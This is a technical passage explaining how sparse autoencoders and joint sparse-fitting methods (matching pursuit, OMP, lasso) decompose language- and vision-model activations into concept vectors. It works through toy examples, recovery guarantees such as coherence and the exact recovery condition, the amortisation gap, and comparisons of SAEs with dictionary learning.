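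*From Flat to Hierarchical* summarises co-firing across a whole dictionary by calculating the effective rank of ZᵀZ, where Z is a table of coefficients with one row per input and one column per concept. Each entry of ZᵀZ adds up the products of two concepts' coefficients across inputs. The paper describes these entries as showing how often two concepts are active together, but a few strong co-occurrences can count as much as many weak ones.

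The effective rank of ZᵀZ can differ from that of the Gram matrix. For example, suppose four nearly identical dog vectors fire on different inputs, equally often and with equal strength. The effective rank of their Gram matrix is close to 1 because the vectors point in almost the same direction, but the effective rank of ZᵀZ is 4 because no two of them fire together. An effective rank can't be interpreted unless the paper reporting it specifies the matrix.

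Co-firing also depends on how the coefficients were computed. If we call a concept active whenever it is among the top *k* by projection, puppy will co-fire with dog on almost every text about dogs because their vectors overlap. With a joint sparse fit, the two may rarely co-fire.

Correlations between concepts in the data can also increase the overlap between an SAE's decoder vectors. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) trained SAEs on artificial data with known concepts. When the SAEs had too many or too few active vectors per input, their decoder vectors mixed correlated concepts, which made the vectors overlap more. Their average absolute cosine was lowest when the number of active vectors was correct. A large overlap in a trained SAE could therefore come from the SAE's settings, even if the model's own concept vectors are well separated.

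Co-firing counts also depend on how much of the input we count over. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou et al., 2026) studies SAEs for vision models, which process an image as a grid of patches. A single visual concept is often split across several SAE vectors, with different vectors active on neighbouring patches of the same region. These vectors may never co-fire within a single patch, even though they frequently co-fire within the same image. The same researchers showed that in DINOv2, a vision model, a patch's true neighbours explain more of its activation than the same number of random patches from the same image. Much of the co-firing between patches therefore reflects real structure in images, so a high count alone doesn't prove that a concept has been split.

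Some SAE designs use both the geometry and the activity of concepts to measure redundancy. *C2R* (2026) penalises redundancy in the activity of concepts, but weights the penalty by the squared cosine between their decoder vectors, so it mainly targets pairs pointing in similar directions. It compares this with OrtSAE, an earlier design that penalises overlap between decoder vectors uniformly. Using both penalties improved results further, which suggests that neither overlap nor activity captures all the redundancy.

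### Overlaps in trained dictionaries

Trained dictionaries can contain many near-duplicate vectors. Valentin and colleagues built dictionaries of 4,096 vectors for Gemma-2-2B, a language model whose activations have 2,304 dimensions, and measured each vector's largest inner product with any other. The Welch bound for this size is 0.014, and in a random dictionary each vector's largest inner product is about 0.08. The dictionaries from their own method, DB-KSVD, had a noticeable spike of vectors with values close to 1. Overlap was greatest when each activation was limited to a few vectors.

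Despite this overlap, DB-KSVD did better than a standard SAE on nearly all of the benchmark's measures. The main exception was how well automatic descriptions predicted when a vector was active. Arranging the vectors in nested groups, with the early groups learned first, greatly reduced the overlap and improved the descriptions. Valentin and colleagues suspect that the reduced overlap helped, but they couldn't tell whether the cause was the vectors themselves or a more accurate choice of coefficients.

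Miller and colleagues fine-tuned four versions of a larger SAE for the same model, with 65,536 vectors, varying the penalty on overlap. For each version, they added up the squared inner products between vectors within random samples of 1,024 active vectors. The version without a penalty had the highest total, and the total fell as the penalty increased. They conclude that SAE vectors don't tend toward orthogonality on their own, but the decrease alone shows only that the penalty reduces overlap. A better comparison is with 1,024 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, for which the expected total is about 227. A total well above this would mean that training had made the vectors overlap more than random directions do.

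A component that all the vectors share can also cause very high overlap. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) used SAE vectors as categories of reasoning and tried to compare sets of categories by how perpendicular their vectors were. Both the average and the maximum absolute cosine were close to 1 in every configuration, so the study switched to comparing the meanings of the categories. An average near 1 means almost all the vectors lie along one line. A large shared component would produce this, though the cosines alone can't show where that component came from.

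Token dictionaries have a milder version of the same problem. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, the unembedding vectors have an average cosine of 0.518 with their mean, so the average cosine between two of them is at least 0.518², or about 0.27. This is more than the largest overlap we would expect among 100,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions. The shared component alone keeps the dictionary's participation ratio below 14, however many tokens it contains. J-lens vectors are derived from unembedding vectors through the averaged Jacobian, which could increase or reduce the overlap. Either way, it makes sense to measure overlap both before and after subtracting the mean vector, because a shared component can hide finer differences.

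The overlap across a whole dictionary doesn't predict the overlap among vectors that are active together. *From Flat to Hierarchical* compared standard SAEs with MP-SAE, which chooses one vector at a time and subtracts its contribution before choosing the next. On four vision models, with 25 times as many vectors as dimensions, the inner products between standard SAE vectors clustered sharply around zero, while those between MP-SAE vectors were more spread out. MP-SAE also had a higher Babel function for the whole dictionary, but a lower one for vectors that were active together. The same reversal occurred in a four-layer language model trained on short stories, with four times as many vectors as dimensions, and Costa and colleagues found it again with 1,000 vectors trained on images of handwritten digits.

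A likely reason is that once MP-SAE subtracts the dog vector's contribution, that contribution no longer gives the puppy vector a high score. Training can then leave similar vectors in the dictionary without selecting them together for the same activation. Standard SAEs score all the vectors at once, so their training puts more pressure on the whole dictionary to stay spread out. DB-KSVD also chooses vectors one at a time during training, which may help explain its near-duplicates.

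Researchers also interpret similar cosine measures differently. *Tree SAE* (2026) treats a high average of each vector's largest cosine as a sign that several vectors represent the same information. *SynthSAEBench* uses the absolute version to measure superposition, a property of the model's concepts that would remain even if the dictionary were perfect. *Sparse but Wrong* treats overlap as a symptom of a badly chosen number of active vectors. Cosines between decoder vectors can't distinguish these explanations. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) instead compares the encoder vector that detects one concept with the decoder vector of another. It penalizes their inner product to discourage duplicates, such as several features for "dog". This comparison is closer to what causes leakage in an SAE, because the encoder vectors determine which concepts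 appear on the list.

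## How does a joint sparse fit work, and when does it find the right concepts?

A joint sparse fit looks for the coefficients a that

minimise ‖x − Da‖², with at most *k* nonzero coefficients and none below zero

where ‖x − Da‖² is the squared length of the remainder. If we already knew which *k* concepts to use, this would be an ordinary least-squares problem, which computers solve quickly even when the coefficients can't be negative. The hard part is choosing the concepts. With dog, puppy, hound and rain there are only six pairs to try, but a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens has more than 10¹⁰² different sets of 25.

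Natarajan (1995), in *Sparse approximate solutions to linear systems*, proved that finding the shortest list that reaches a given accuracy is NP-hard. A fast method that worked for every dictionary and every activation would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Nguyen, Soussen and colleagues (2019) show in *NP-hardness of ℓ0 minimization problems* that the problem remains NP-hard when coefficients must be nonnegative. The proofs start from a puzzle in this family, which is to decide whether some of the triplets in a given collection cover each of *m* items exactly once. Each triplet becomes a vector with a 1 for each of its three items and 0 elsewhere, and x is a vector of *m* ones. Because each vector has only three nonzero entries, *m*/3 of them can cover all *m* entries of x only if no two overlap. An exact decomposition with *m*/3 vectors therefore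 exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. All the coefficients in that decomposition are 1, so the argument still holds when negative coefficients are ruled out.

Jokar and Pfetsch (2007), in *Exact and Approximate Sparse Solutions of Underdetermined Linear Equations*, use branch-and-cut on the exact problem, a search that can discard whole groups of candidate sets without checking each one. Because the problem is NP-hard, we can't expect such a search to be fast in every case, but Tropp (2004) argues in *Greed is Good* that it is still reasonable to look for a fast method that works on a particular dictionary. The methods used in practice all give up the guarantee of finding the best set for speed.

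### Picking one concept at a time

Matching pursuit starts with the same scores as a ranked list but takes only the top concept before scoring again:

1. Compute the inner product of the remainder with every concept vector. At the start, the remainder is the whole activation.
2. Pick the concept with the highest score.
3. Add that score to the concept's coefficient, and subtract the score times the concept vector from the remainder.
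4. Repeat until the list is long enough or the remainder is small enough.

When the method picks concept *j* with score *c*, it subtracts *c*Gᵢⱼ from the score of every other concept *i*, where Gᵢⱼ is the overlap between the vectors for *i* and *j*. For 3 dog + 1 rain, this removes all the leakage that ranked puppy and hound above rain.

| Concept | First score | Score after subtracting 3 dog |
|---|---|---|
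| dog | 3 | 0 |
| puppy | 2.4 | 0 |
| hound | 1.8 | 0 |
| rain | 1 | 1 |

The second pick is rain, and nothing remains.

Matching pursuit is less accurate when the active concepts overlap. Suppose x = 2 dog + 1 puppy = (2.8, 0.6, 0). Dog scores 2.8, of which 0.8 comes from its overlap with puppy, and the method uses the whole 2.8 as dog's coefficient. Subtracting 2.8 dog leaves (0, 0.6, 0), on which puppy scores only 0.36. The two picks are the right concepts, but their coefficients are 2.8 and 0.36 instead of 2 and 1, and a remainder of length 0.48 is left over.

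Dog's score on this new remainder is −0.288, so the next step should lower dog's coefficient. If the method allows that, it alternates between dog and puppy, cutting the error in each coefficient by 36% per round, and the coefficients approach 2 and 1 without ever reaching them. The version in Costa and colleagues' MP-SAE picks the largest score rather than the largest absolute score. In our dictionary, it would stop at 2.8 for dog and 0.36 for puppy, because no concept would still have a positive score.

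Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) corrects the amounts. It picks concepts in the same way as matching pursuit, but after each pick it recalculates the coefficients of all the concepts picked so far by least squares. Once it has picked dog and puppy, the refit gives exactly 2 and 1. The remainder is then perpendicular to every chosen vector, so OMP never picks the same concept twice. In matching pursuit, the remainder is guaranteed to be perpendicular only to the latest pick, although *From Flat to Hierarchical* reports that in MP-SAE it is often nearly perpendicular to the earlier ones too. If the coefficients must be nonnegative, the refit has to include that constraint, and an early pick's coefficient can fall to zero, which removes the concept from the selection.

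Standard OMP has no sign constraint and picks the concept whose score has the largest absolute value. This changes the result for 2 dog + 1 puppy. After the first pick, hound scores −0.48 and puppy 0.36, so OMP picks hound, and the refit gives 3.25 dog − 0.75 hound. This sum equals (2.8, 0.6, 0) exactly, but it includes a negative amount of hound, a concept that isn't there. A nonnegativity constraint prevents the mistake here by excluding hound from the second pick.

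The constraint has this effect only because the dictionary doesn't contain the opposite of the hound vector. Nguyen and colleagues use the fact that any signed problem becomes a nonnegative one if we add the negative of every vector to the dictionary. If a network uses opposite directions for two different concepts, as the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues did, the dictionary needs both vectors, and nonnegativity no longer determines which one to use.

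Gradient pursuit, which Blumensath and Davies introduced in *Gradient Pursuits* (2008), approximates OMP with less computation. Instead of solving the least-squares problem after each pick, it moves all the chosen coefficients in the direction that reduces the error fastest, and calculates how far to go. For 2 dog + 1 puppy, the simplest version gives the same 2.8 and 0.36 as matching pursuit, because after the first pick dog's score is zero and only puppy's coefficient moves. A second version adjusts the direction so that the new step doesn't undo the previous one. It adds 1 puppy and subtracts 0.8 dog in the same step, which gives 2 and 1. With longer lists it only approximates OMP, because the adjustment accounts for only the previous step.

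Blumensath and Davies compared the methods on random dictionaries of 256 vectors in 128 dimensions. With 12 active vectors, OMP needed 12 steps to reduce the error to almost zero, the two gradient methods needed slightly more, and matching pursuit needed nearly 100. Matching pursuit found exactly the right set in 90% of cases only when fewer than 20 vectors were active. The better gradient method reached that rate with up to 28, and OMP did better still.

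All these methods score the whole dictionary at every step, so a list of 25 concepts takes 25 times as much computation as a ranked list. With 128,000 vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the 25 steps take about 13 billion multiplications. OMP's refit adds little. By Blumensath and Davies's count, one common implementation needs about 200,000 extra operations at the 25th step. Gradient pursuit saves more when the list is long. Its inventors applied it to an audio recording with 110,592 samples, where exact OMP would have needed too much memory.

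We can also avoid rescoring the dictionary by storing the Gram matrix, since each update then needs only one column of the matrix. This is easy for a dictionary of 4,096 vectors, but for 128,000 tokens the matrix has 16 billion entries.

### Penalising the total instead of counting

The L1-penalised fit, or lasso, replaces the limit on the number of concepts with a charge on their total strength. With nonnegative coefficients, it minimises

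½‖x − Da‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)

where λ sets the size of the charge. (Without the sign constraint, the sum uses absolute values.) A related method called basis pursuit insists on a perfect fit and finds the one with the smallest total. Both problems are convex, which means that an algorithm can keep improving its answer without getting stuck at one that is only locally best.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) solves the L1 problem with FISTA, a faster version of a simple loop. The loop raises or lowers each coefficient in proportion to its concept's score on the remainder, subtracts a small constant from every coefficient, and sets any negative ones to zero. One pass takes about as much computation as one step of matching pursuit, but the number of passes depends on the accuracy we want rather than on the number of active concepts.

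The L1 penalty makes the coefficients too small. For 3 dog + 1 rain and λ = 0.5, the fit gives 2.5 dog + 0.5 rain. Both concepts lose 0.5, which is a sixth of dog but half of rain, and at λ = 1 rain drops out of the fit. For 2 dog + 1 puppy at λ = 0.5, the fit gives 1.72 dog + 0.72 puppy. The usual remedy is to keep the concepts that the L1 fit selects and recalculate their coefficients by least squares, as OMP does. This restores the amounts, but it can't bring back a concept that the penalty has removed.

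The L1 fit considers all the concepts together, so it doesn't depend on a first pick. For the activation 1 dog + 2 puppy = (2.6, 1.2, 0), puppy has the highest score, 2.8, so OMP picks it first. Subtracting 2.8 puppy leaves (0.36, −0.48, 0), on which hound scores 0.6 and dog only 0.36. OMP then picks hound and returns 2.8 puppy + 0.6 hound, an exact fit with positive coefficients but one wrong concept. Basis pursuit returns 1 dog + 2 puppy, because those coefficients sum to 3, less than the 3.4 for OMP's answer. The two concepts with the highest projection scores, puppy at 2.8 and dog at 2.6, are also the correct pair, so a ranked list can be right where OMP is wrong when the active concepts overlap.

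Tropp cites evidence that basis pursuit is more powerful than OMP, but Blumensath and Davies note that greedy methods such as OMP sometimes do better.

An early use of such a fit in interpretability was SpLiCE, a 2024 method for CLIP, a model that places images and texts in one shared space. SpLiCE describes an image's embedding as a sparse nonnegative sum of word embeddings, so the result is a short list of words with an amount for each. Later work applied the same idea to learned dictionaries. For example, *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) describes a procedure that keeps an SAE's decoder vectors but replaces its encoder with a fit to each activation, by matching pursuit or gradient pursuit. The J-lens fits of Gurnee and colleagues again use words as the dictionary, but inside a language model.

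### When the fit is guaranteed to be right

Suppose that *k* concepts are active, that there is no remainder, and that the dictionary has coherence μ, the largest overlap between any two of its vectors. Tropp proved that OMP and basis pursuit both find the right concepts and the right amounts whenever

*k* < (1 + 1/μ)/2

As he notes, Donoho and Elad had published this bound for basis pursuit in 2003. To see why it works for OMP, let *A* be the largest coefficient. The concept with that coefficient scores at least *A* − (*k* − 1)μ*A*, because each of the other *k* − 1 active concepts can lower its score by at most μ*A*. An inactive concept scores at most *k*μ*A*. When the bound holds, the first number is larger, so the first pick is an active concept. After the refit, the remainder is still a weighted sum of the same *k* vectors, so the same argument applies to each later pick until OMP has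 found all *k* concepts.

A ranked list has to pass a harder test, because the weakest active concept, and not only the strongest, must outscore every inactive one. If the weakest coefficient is *ρ* times the strongest, the same reasoning guarantees a correct ranking only when

*k* < (1 + *ρ*/μ)/2

The two bounds agree if all the strengths are equal. With a coherence of 0.02, both OMP and a ranking are guaranteed to recover up to 25 concepts. But if the weakest concept is a quarter as strong as the strongest, the guarantee for the ranking falls to 6, while OMP's stays at 25. Unequal strengths can also help OMP. *Relaxed Recovery Conditions for OMP/OLS* (2014) shows that its coherence condition becomes less strict when the coefficients, sorted by size, decrease fast enough, with or without a limited amount of noise. A dominant concept is easy to pick first, and once OMP has removed it, it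 no longer interferes with finding the weaker ones.

The coherence bound can be much stricter than necessary. In our example μ is 0.8, so the bound covers only *k* = 1, even though OMP correctly recovered both dog and rain. The Babel function, which adds up one vector's overlaps with several others, gives a better bound when large overlaps are rare. Tropp constructs an infinite sequence of vectors in which neighbours overlap by 0.2, vectors two places apart by 0.04, and so on. For this sequence, the coherence bound guarantees recovery of only two active vectors, but the Babel function guarantees recovery of any finite number.

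Tropp's exact recovery condition is sharper still, because it applies to one specific active set. For each inactive concept, we find the weighted sum of the active vectors that comes closest to it, and add up the absolute values of the weights. If this total is below 1 for every inactive concept, OMP and basis pursuit recover the active set whatever the concepts' strengths. This works for OMP because its remainder always lies in the space spanned by the active vectors, so an inactive concept's score is a weighted sum of the active concepts' scores, with those same weights. When the absolute values of the weights total less than 1, that score can't exceed the largest active score.

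| Active pair | Hardest inactive concept | Total weight | Recovery guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog, rain | puppy ≈ 0.8 dog | 0.8 | yes |
| puppy, hound | dog = 0.8 puppy + 0.6 hound | 1.4 | no |
| dog, hound | puppy = 1.25 dog − 0.75 hound | 2 | no |
| dog, puppy | hound = 1.67 dog − 1.33 puppy | 3 | no |

For dog and rain, the total is 0.8 for puppy and 0.6 for hound, so the condition holds. When it fails, the fit may still succeed for some strengths, as nonnegative OMP did for 2 dog + 1 puppy but not for 1 dog + 2 puppy. Tropp also proves a partial converse for ordinary OMP. If every decomposition into *k* vectors is unique but the condition fails for some active set, OMP gets some combination of those concepts wrong.

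Constraining the coefficients to be nonnegative weakens the requirement for basis pursuit, because the weights can then keep their signs when we add them up. The total becomes 1.67 − 1.33 = 0.33 for dog and puppy and 0.5 for dog and hound, so basis pursuit recovers any positive mixture of either pair. The total for puppy and hound stays at 1.4 because both weights are already positive.

We can't check the exact recovery condition on a real activation without already knowing which concepts are active, so in practice any guarantee has to be based on the dictionary as a whole. A dictionary of 100,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions has a coherence of about 0.10, which guarantees recovery of only up to *k* = 5 active concepts. Even a dictionary that reached the Welch bound, the lowest coherence possible at this size, would guarantee only 33. For unembedding vectors with an average cosine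 of at least 0.27, the guarantee is at most 2, and a near-duplicate pair reduces it to 1.

These are worst-case results, and OMP usually does much better. A random dictionary like those in Blumensath and Davies's tests typically has a coherence of about 0.37, which guarantees recovery of only one active vector. Their better gradient method still found the right set in 90% of cases with 28 active vectors. Livshits and Temlyakov prove in *Sparse approximation and recovery by greedy algorithms* that OMP recovers a random combination of *k* vectors with high probability in slightly more than *k* steps.

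In a case closer to language models, with a million concepts and 100 of them active, Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that nonlinear recovery, which includes the L1 fit, needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000. A typical activation has 4,096 dimensions, which is enough for nonlinear recovery but not for linear recovery. Both figures come from formulas that hold only up to an unknown constant, set to 1 here, so the difference in how fast the two requirements grow matters more than the exact numbers. The linear figure is for estimating the coefficients with a fixed linear map. Ranking the concepts correctly is easier, which is why a ranked list of 100 equally strong random concepts in 4,096 dimensions could be almost entirely correct.

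The favourable results assume that the overlaps are random, but related concepts probably overlap because they are related. Costa and colleagues cite a theorem that covers part of this case, showing that matching pursuit can recover the active components of a highly coherent dictionary if the large overlaps occur only within small groups of vectors. Our example has this structure, with the three dog words in one group and rain in another. All the mistakes so far have been within the dog group, about which of its words are active.

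### A perfect fit with the wrong concepts

The clearest failure comes from adding one puppy and one hound. The activation is (0.8, 0.6, 0) + (0.6, −0.8, 0) = (1.4, −0.2, 0). Puppy and hound are perpendicular, so each scores exactly 1. Dog overlaps with both and scores 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4, so OMP picks it first. This leaves (0, −0.2, 0), on which hound has the only positive score. The refit gives

1.25 dog + 0.25 hound = (1.25, 0, 0) + (0.15, −0.2, 0) = (1.4, −0.2, 0)

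This answer leaves no remainder, has positive coefficients, and uses only two concepts, so it satisfies every condition we set at the start. But it misses puppy and includes a large amount of dog, which wasn't in the original mixture. Basis pursuit gives the same answer because it minimizes the sum of the coefficients, and 1.25 + 0.25 is less than 1 + 1. A ranked list also puts dog first.

An exhaustive search wouldn't show which pair is correct, because both pairs fit perfectly. The dictionary's spark is 3, which is too low to guarantee that a two-concept decomposition is unique.

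If we tilt hound toward rain by a thousandth of its length, puppy + hound becomes the only exact decomposition with two concepts, so an exhaustive search would find it. OMP still starts with dog, because dog is the best single concept for this activation, and then adds hound. These two leave a remainder of length 0.00075, which OMP removes by adding a small amount of rain. Basis pursuit also returns the three-concept answer, whose total is about 1.5. The right answer is unique in principle, but any real activation would contain enough noise to hide a difference of 0.00075.

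A small remainder is therefore good evidence that the list reconstructs the activation, but much weaker evidence that it names the right concepts. How much weaker depends on the dictionary. If no small group of other vectors can closely approximate the reported ones, few other lists will fit equally well.

### Noise, missing concepts and the length of the list

So far we have assumed that the right concepts reproduce the activation exactly, but in practice they leave a remainder. Tropp proves that if the Babel function for *k* vectors is at most 1/3, OMP's remainder after *k* picks is at most √(1 + 6*k*) times as long as the smallest possible one. For 25 concepts this factor is 12.3, and Tropp advises reading the result qualitatively. The bound doesn't help with J-lens vectors, where a sparse sum accounts for at most 10% of the variance. If the best fit captures 10% of the activation's squared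 length, its remainder is still 95% as long as the activation. The bound then allows OMP a remainder about 12 times that long, while reporting no concepts at all would leave a remainder only as long as the activation itself.

More usefully, the proof shows that OMP's next pick belongs to the best list as long as the current remainder is sufficiently longer than the best possible one. The first few picks are therefore the safest, and those made when the remainder has almost stopped shrinking are the least certain.

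Natarajan proved that the greedy method reaches a given error using at most a certain multiple of the number of vectors in the shortest list that reaches half that error. For 100,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions and an allowed remainder a tenth as long as the activation, the multiple is about 2.7. It can be far larger if the dictionary barely covers some directions. Like Tropp's bound on the remainder, this guarantee concerns how well the list fits, so a list can satisfy it and still contain the wrong concepts.

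Noise has a larger effect on a joint fit when the chosen vectors overlap. In 2 dog + 1 puppy, only the 0.6 in the second coordinate separates puppy from dog. If noise lowers it to 0.3, OMP's coefficient for puppy falls from 1 to 0.5, while puppy's projection score falls only from 2.6 to 2.42. If noise lowers it to −0.1, OMP returns 2.725 dog + 0.125 hound, with no puppy, while the ranking by projection score still has dog first and puppy second.

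A concept missing from the dictionary causes a different kind of error. Suppose the network has a concept *wolf* with the vector (0.8, −0.6, 0), but our dictionary doesn't contain it. For an activation of 1 wolf, OMP returns 0.96 hound + 0.28 puppy and leaves no remainder, so we get no sign that a concept is missing. In thousands of dimensions, a few vectors will rarely combine to equal a missing one exactly, so there will usually be a remainder. But the fit will still use whichever vectors are nearest, and we won't be able to tell from the list which concepts are really there.

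Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested how much a bad dictionary matters, using artificial data with known concepts. With the true dictionary, the L1 fit recovered the concepts almost perfectly at every size they tried, including in combinations held out of the training data. It did much worse with a dictionary learned by an SAE, because many of the learned vectors pointed in the wrong directions, which a more careful fit can't correct.

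Finally, someone has to choose *k*, the number of concepts in the list. If *k* is too small, weak concepts are left out, and one vector may stand in for several, as dog did for puppy and hound. If *k* is too large, the fit starts to describe noise. The error can't be used to tell where this begins, because the error falls with almost every extra concept. For example, even if an activation pointed in a random direction and contained no concepts, a list of 25 vectors from a random dictionary of 100,000 in 4,096 dimensions would still account for about 8% of its squared length.

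Instead of fixing *k*, a researcher can stop when the remainder falls below a chosen length, but this requires an estimate of how much of the activation is noise. Choosing λ for the L1 fit requires the same estimate. Greedy methods make it easy to compare lists of different sizes, since the first 10 picks are the same whether we stop there or go on to 25. With an L1 fit, a concept can join the list as λ decreases and leave it again later. Gurnee and colleagues set the cutoff for their count of active concepts by comparing the improvement from each new J-lens vector with the improvement expected by chance from a random direction.

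## How close do sparse autoencoders come to a joint fit?

A joint sparse fit starts from scratch on every activation, which becomes expensive when a researcher wants to decompose millions of them. An SAE avoids the search, because its encoder computes all the coefficients in one pass, at about the cost of a single step of matching pursuit. For each concept *i*, the encoder first computes a score:

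pᵢ = wᵢᵀ(x − b) + cᵢ

Here wᵢ is the concept's encoder vector, b is the decoder's constant offset, and cᵢ is a bias, a number that raises or lowers the score. A nonlinear function then sets most of the scores to zero. ReLU zeroes negative scores, JumpReLU zeroes all scores below a learned threshold, and TopK zeroes all but the *k* largest. The remaining scores are the coefficients.

If every encoder vector equaled its concept's decoder vector, and the offset and biases were zero, a TopK SAE would perform top-k projection. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, start close to this case by initializing the encoder as a copy of the decoder, then let training change the two separately.

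This freedom lets an SAE do better than a ranking. In a ranking, concept *j* leaks onto concept *i* in proportion to dᵢᵀdⱼ, which the dictionary determines. In an SAE, the leakage is proportional to wᵢᵀdⱼ, which training can make small even when the two concept vectors overlap heavily. Suppose the dictionary contains only dog, puppy and rain, and the activation is 2 dog + 1 puppy + 1 rain = (2.8, 0.6, 1).

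| Concept | Decoder vector | Encoder vector | Projection score | Encoder score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 0, 0) | (1, −1.33, 0) | 2.8 | 2 |
| puppy | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | (0, 1.67, 0) | 2.6 | 1 |
| rain | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

These encoder vectors cancel all the leakage, so one multiplication gives the same answer as a joint fit. But the answer is also as sensitive to noise as a least-squares fit. The squared length of dog's encoder vector is 2.8, which is dog's variance inflation factor.

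Full cancellation is possible here because the three vectors are linearly independent. Once we put hound back, dog equals 0.8 puppy + 0.6 hound, so dog's encoder score on *dog* must be 0.8 times its score on *puppy* plus 0.6 times its score on *hound*. If dog's encoder responds to *dog*, it must also respond to *puppy* or *hound*. A negative bias can suppress that response when puppy or hound is weak, but not when it is strong. Matching pursuit avoids this by subtracting the first concept before it scores the others. An SAE encoder computes all its scores from the original activation, so it can't correct two coefficients that account for the same part of that activation.

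### The amortisation gap

Using one trained encoder for all inputs is called amortised inference, because it spreads the computation used in training over every later use. The amortisation gap is the difference between the coefficients the encoder produces and the best sparse coefficients an unrestricted method could find.

O'Neill and colleagues prove that this gap can't be zero for an SAE if there are more concepts than dimensions and at least two can be active at once, even where a joint fit could recover every concept exactly. Take the red, green and blue vectors that lie 120 degrees apart in a plane. If the encoder vectors are the same as the colour vectors, an activation of 1 red gives scores of 1 for red and −0.5 for green and blue. ReLU removes the negative scores, leaving the right answer. But an activation of 1 red + 1 green gives red and green only 0.5 each, because each lowers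 the other's score. Doubling the encoder vectors would correct this mixture, but pure red would then score 2 instead of 1.

The proof generalises this conflict. When only one concept is active, every other concept must score zero or less, so that ReLU removes it. When two are active, the scores before ReLU are the sums of the scores for each one alone. Red's coefficient can therefore be correct both alone and alongside green only if green alone gives red a score of exactly zero. The same applies to every pair, so a table of scores for all *n* concepts, presented one at a time, must have zeros everywhere except on the diagonal. Such a table has rank *n*, but the encoder computes every score from the *d* numbers in the activation, so the rank can be at most *d*, which is smaller than *n*.

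The theorem concerns exact recovery of every possible combination in a single pass, not the size of the errors on typical inputs. O'Neill and colleagues point out that earlier work had proved one-pass encoders can succeed with high probability on random combinations. An encoder with several layers can also avoid the limit.

To measure the gap, they generated artificial activations with 16 concepts in 8 dimensions, 3 of them active at a time. They scored each method by matching each estimated coefficient to a true one and averaging the absolute correlations. When they supplied the true dictionary, an encoder with an extra hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the SAE encoder, and optimising the coefficients separately for each activation scored highest.

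The results changed when the methods also had to learn the dictionary. Optimising the coefficients over the SAE's learned dictionary scored about the same as using the SAE encoder. Sparse coding, which optimised the coefficients for each activation throughout training, did best, by more than 10%. A joint fit was therefore much more useful while the dictionary was being learned than afterwards.

### Matching pursuit as the encoder

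MP-SAE, the design in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, builds a joint fit into training by using a fixed number of matching pursuit steps as the encoder's layers. Each step uses the decoder vectors to score the part of the activation not yet reconstructed, so the encoder has no weights of its own. Training adjusts these vectors to work well with the whole sequence of picks.

The paper tests this on artificial data with 20 concepts in a hierarchy of 11 parents, 3 of which have 3 children each. Vectors at different levels are perpendicular, while those at the same level can overlap. A ReLU SAE and BatchTopK, which applies the TopK limit across a batch of activations instead of to each one, preserved the overlaps within each level, but their child vectors partly merged with the parents. A Matryoshka SAE, which learns its vectors in nested groups, kept the levels apart but gave siblings negative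 overlaps that the true vectors didn't have. MP-SAE recovered both the overlaps within levels and the separation between them when the overlaps were low or moderate, but it too failed when they were high.

This is good evidence that the choice of encoder affects which concepts an SAE learns, since the true vectors were known. But the test data had the structure that matching pursuit handles well, and according to the paper, the method may work less well for flat or categorical concepts. Its greedy choices may also be fragile under extreme noise.

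On activations from four vision models, whose true concepts are unknown, MP-SAE explained more of the variance than the other SAEs with the same number of active vectors. It also let researchers change that number after training. Each additional step of matching pursuit reduces the error or leaves it unchanged, but a TopK SAE trained for one value of *k* may reconstruct worse when *k* increases, because its encoder scores the extra concepts without checking whether the earlier ones already account for the same part of the activation.

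Costa and colleagues found that the first vectors picked by an MP-SAE trained on handwritten digits tended to resemble whole digits, and later picks added individual pen strokes. Of the other SAEs, the ReLU version mostly learned whole digits and the rest mostly learned pen strokes.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* found a similar difference in CLIP, the image-and-text model, after training SAEs on photographs and their captions. Most vectors of the standard SAEs responded almost entirely to images or almost entirely to text, while many MP-SAE vectors responded to both. The suggested explanation is that once matching pursuit has subtracted what is specific to images or text, the remainder contains more of what they share. This is plausible, but a vector that responds to both doesn't necessarily represent the same concept in each.

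### Is the encoder or the dictionary at fault?

If an SAE gives the wrong concepts, its encoder may have computed the wrong coefficients for a good dictionary, or the dictionary may lack the right vectors. Barin-Pacela and colleagues separate these explanations by keeping a trained SAE's dictionary fixed and changing only how they compute the coefficients. They compare the encoder's coefficients with those from two L1-penalised fits, one started from zero and the other from the encoder's coefficients.

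On the artificial data, neither fit recovered the true concepts meaningfully better than the encoder did. Since the same L1 fit works almost perfectly with the true dictionary, the problem was the SAE's dictionary.

The encoder also influences which dictionary the SAE learns. The same study tested DL-FISTA, which alternates between an L1 fit to each activation and an update of the dictionary. With 100 concepts in 47 dimensions and 10 concepts active, DL-FISTA's correlation with the true concepts rose from roughly 0.5 to 0.98 with about 1,000 training examples. The SAEs did not match this however much data they received. If a one-pass encoder attributes some of puppy's contribution to dog during training, the update will tend to pull the dog vector toward puppy, and a better fit applied later to the same dictionary will still use the distorted vector.

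Careful fitting during training doesn't solve the problem when there are many concepts. With 5,000 concepts, the vectors DL-FISTA learned had a cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones, and its recovery was about as poor as the SAEs'.

KSVD, a dictionary-learning algorithm about 20 years old, also fits each activation during training. It first holds the dictionary fixed and chooses a few vectors and their coefficients for each activation. Then it updates the vectors one at a time. For each vector, it takes the activations that use it, subtracts the other vectors' contributions, and finds the direction that best fits what is left. Stanford AI Lab estimates that a simple implementation would need over 30 days to produce a dictionary for a language model. DB-KSVD, a faster version by Valentin and colleagues, takes 8 minutes.

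Valentin and colleagues learned dictionaries of 4,096 and 16,384 vectors from 2.6 million activations of Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, with 20, 40 or 80 active vectors per activation. The dictionaries were competitive with SAEs on all six measures used from SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs. Stanford AI Lab suggests that both methods may be close to the theoretical limit, since they perform similarly despite being so different.

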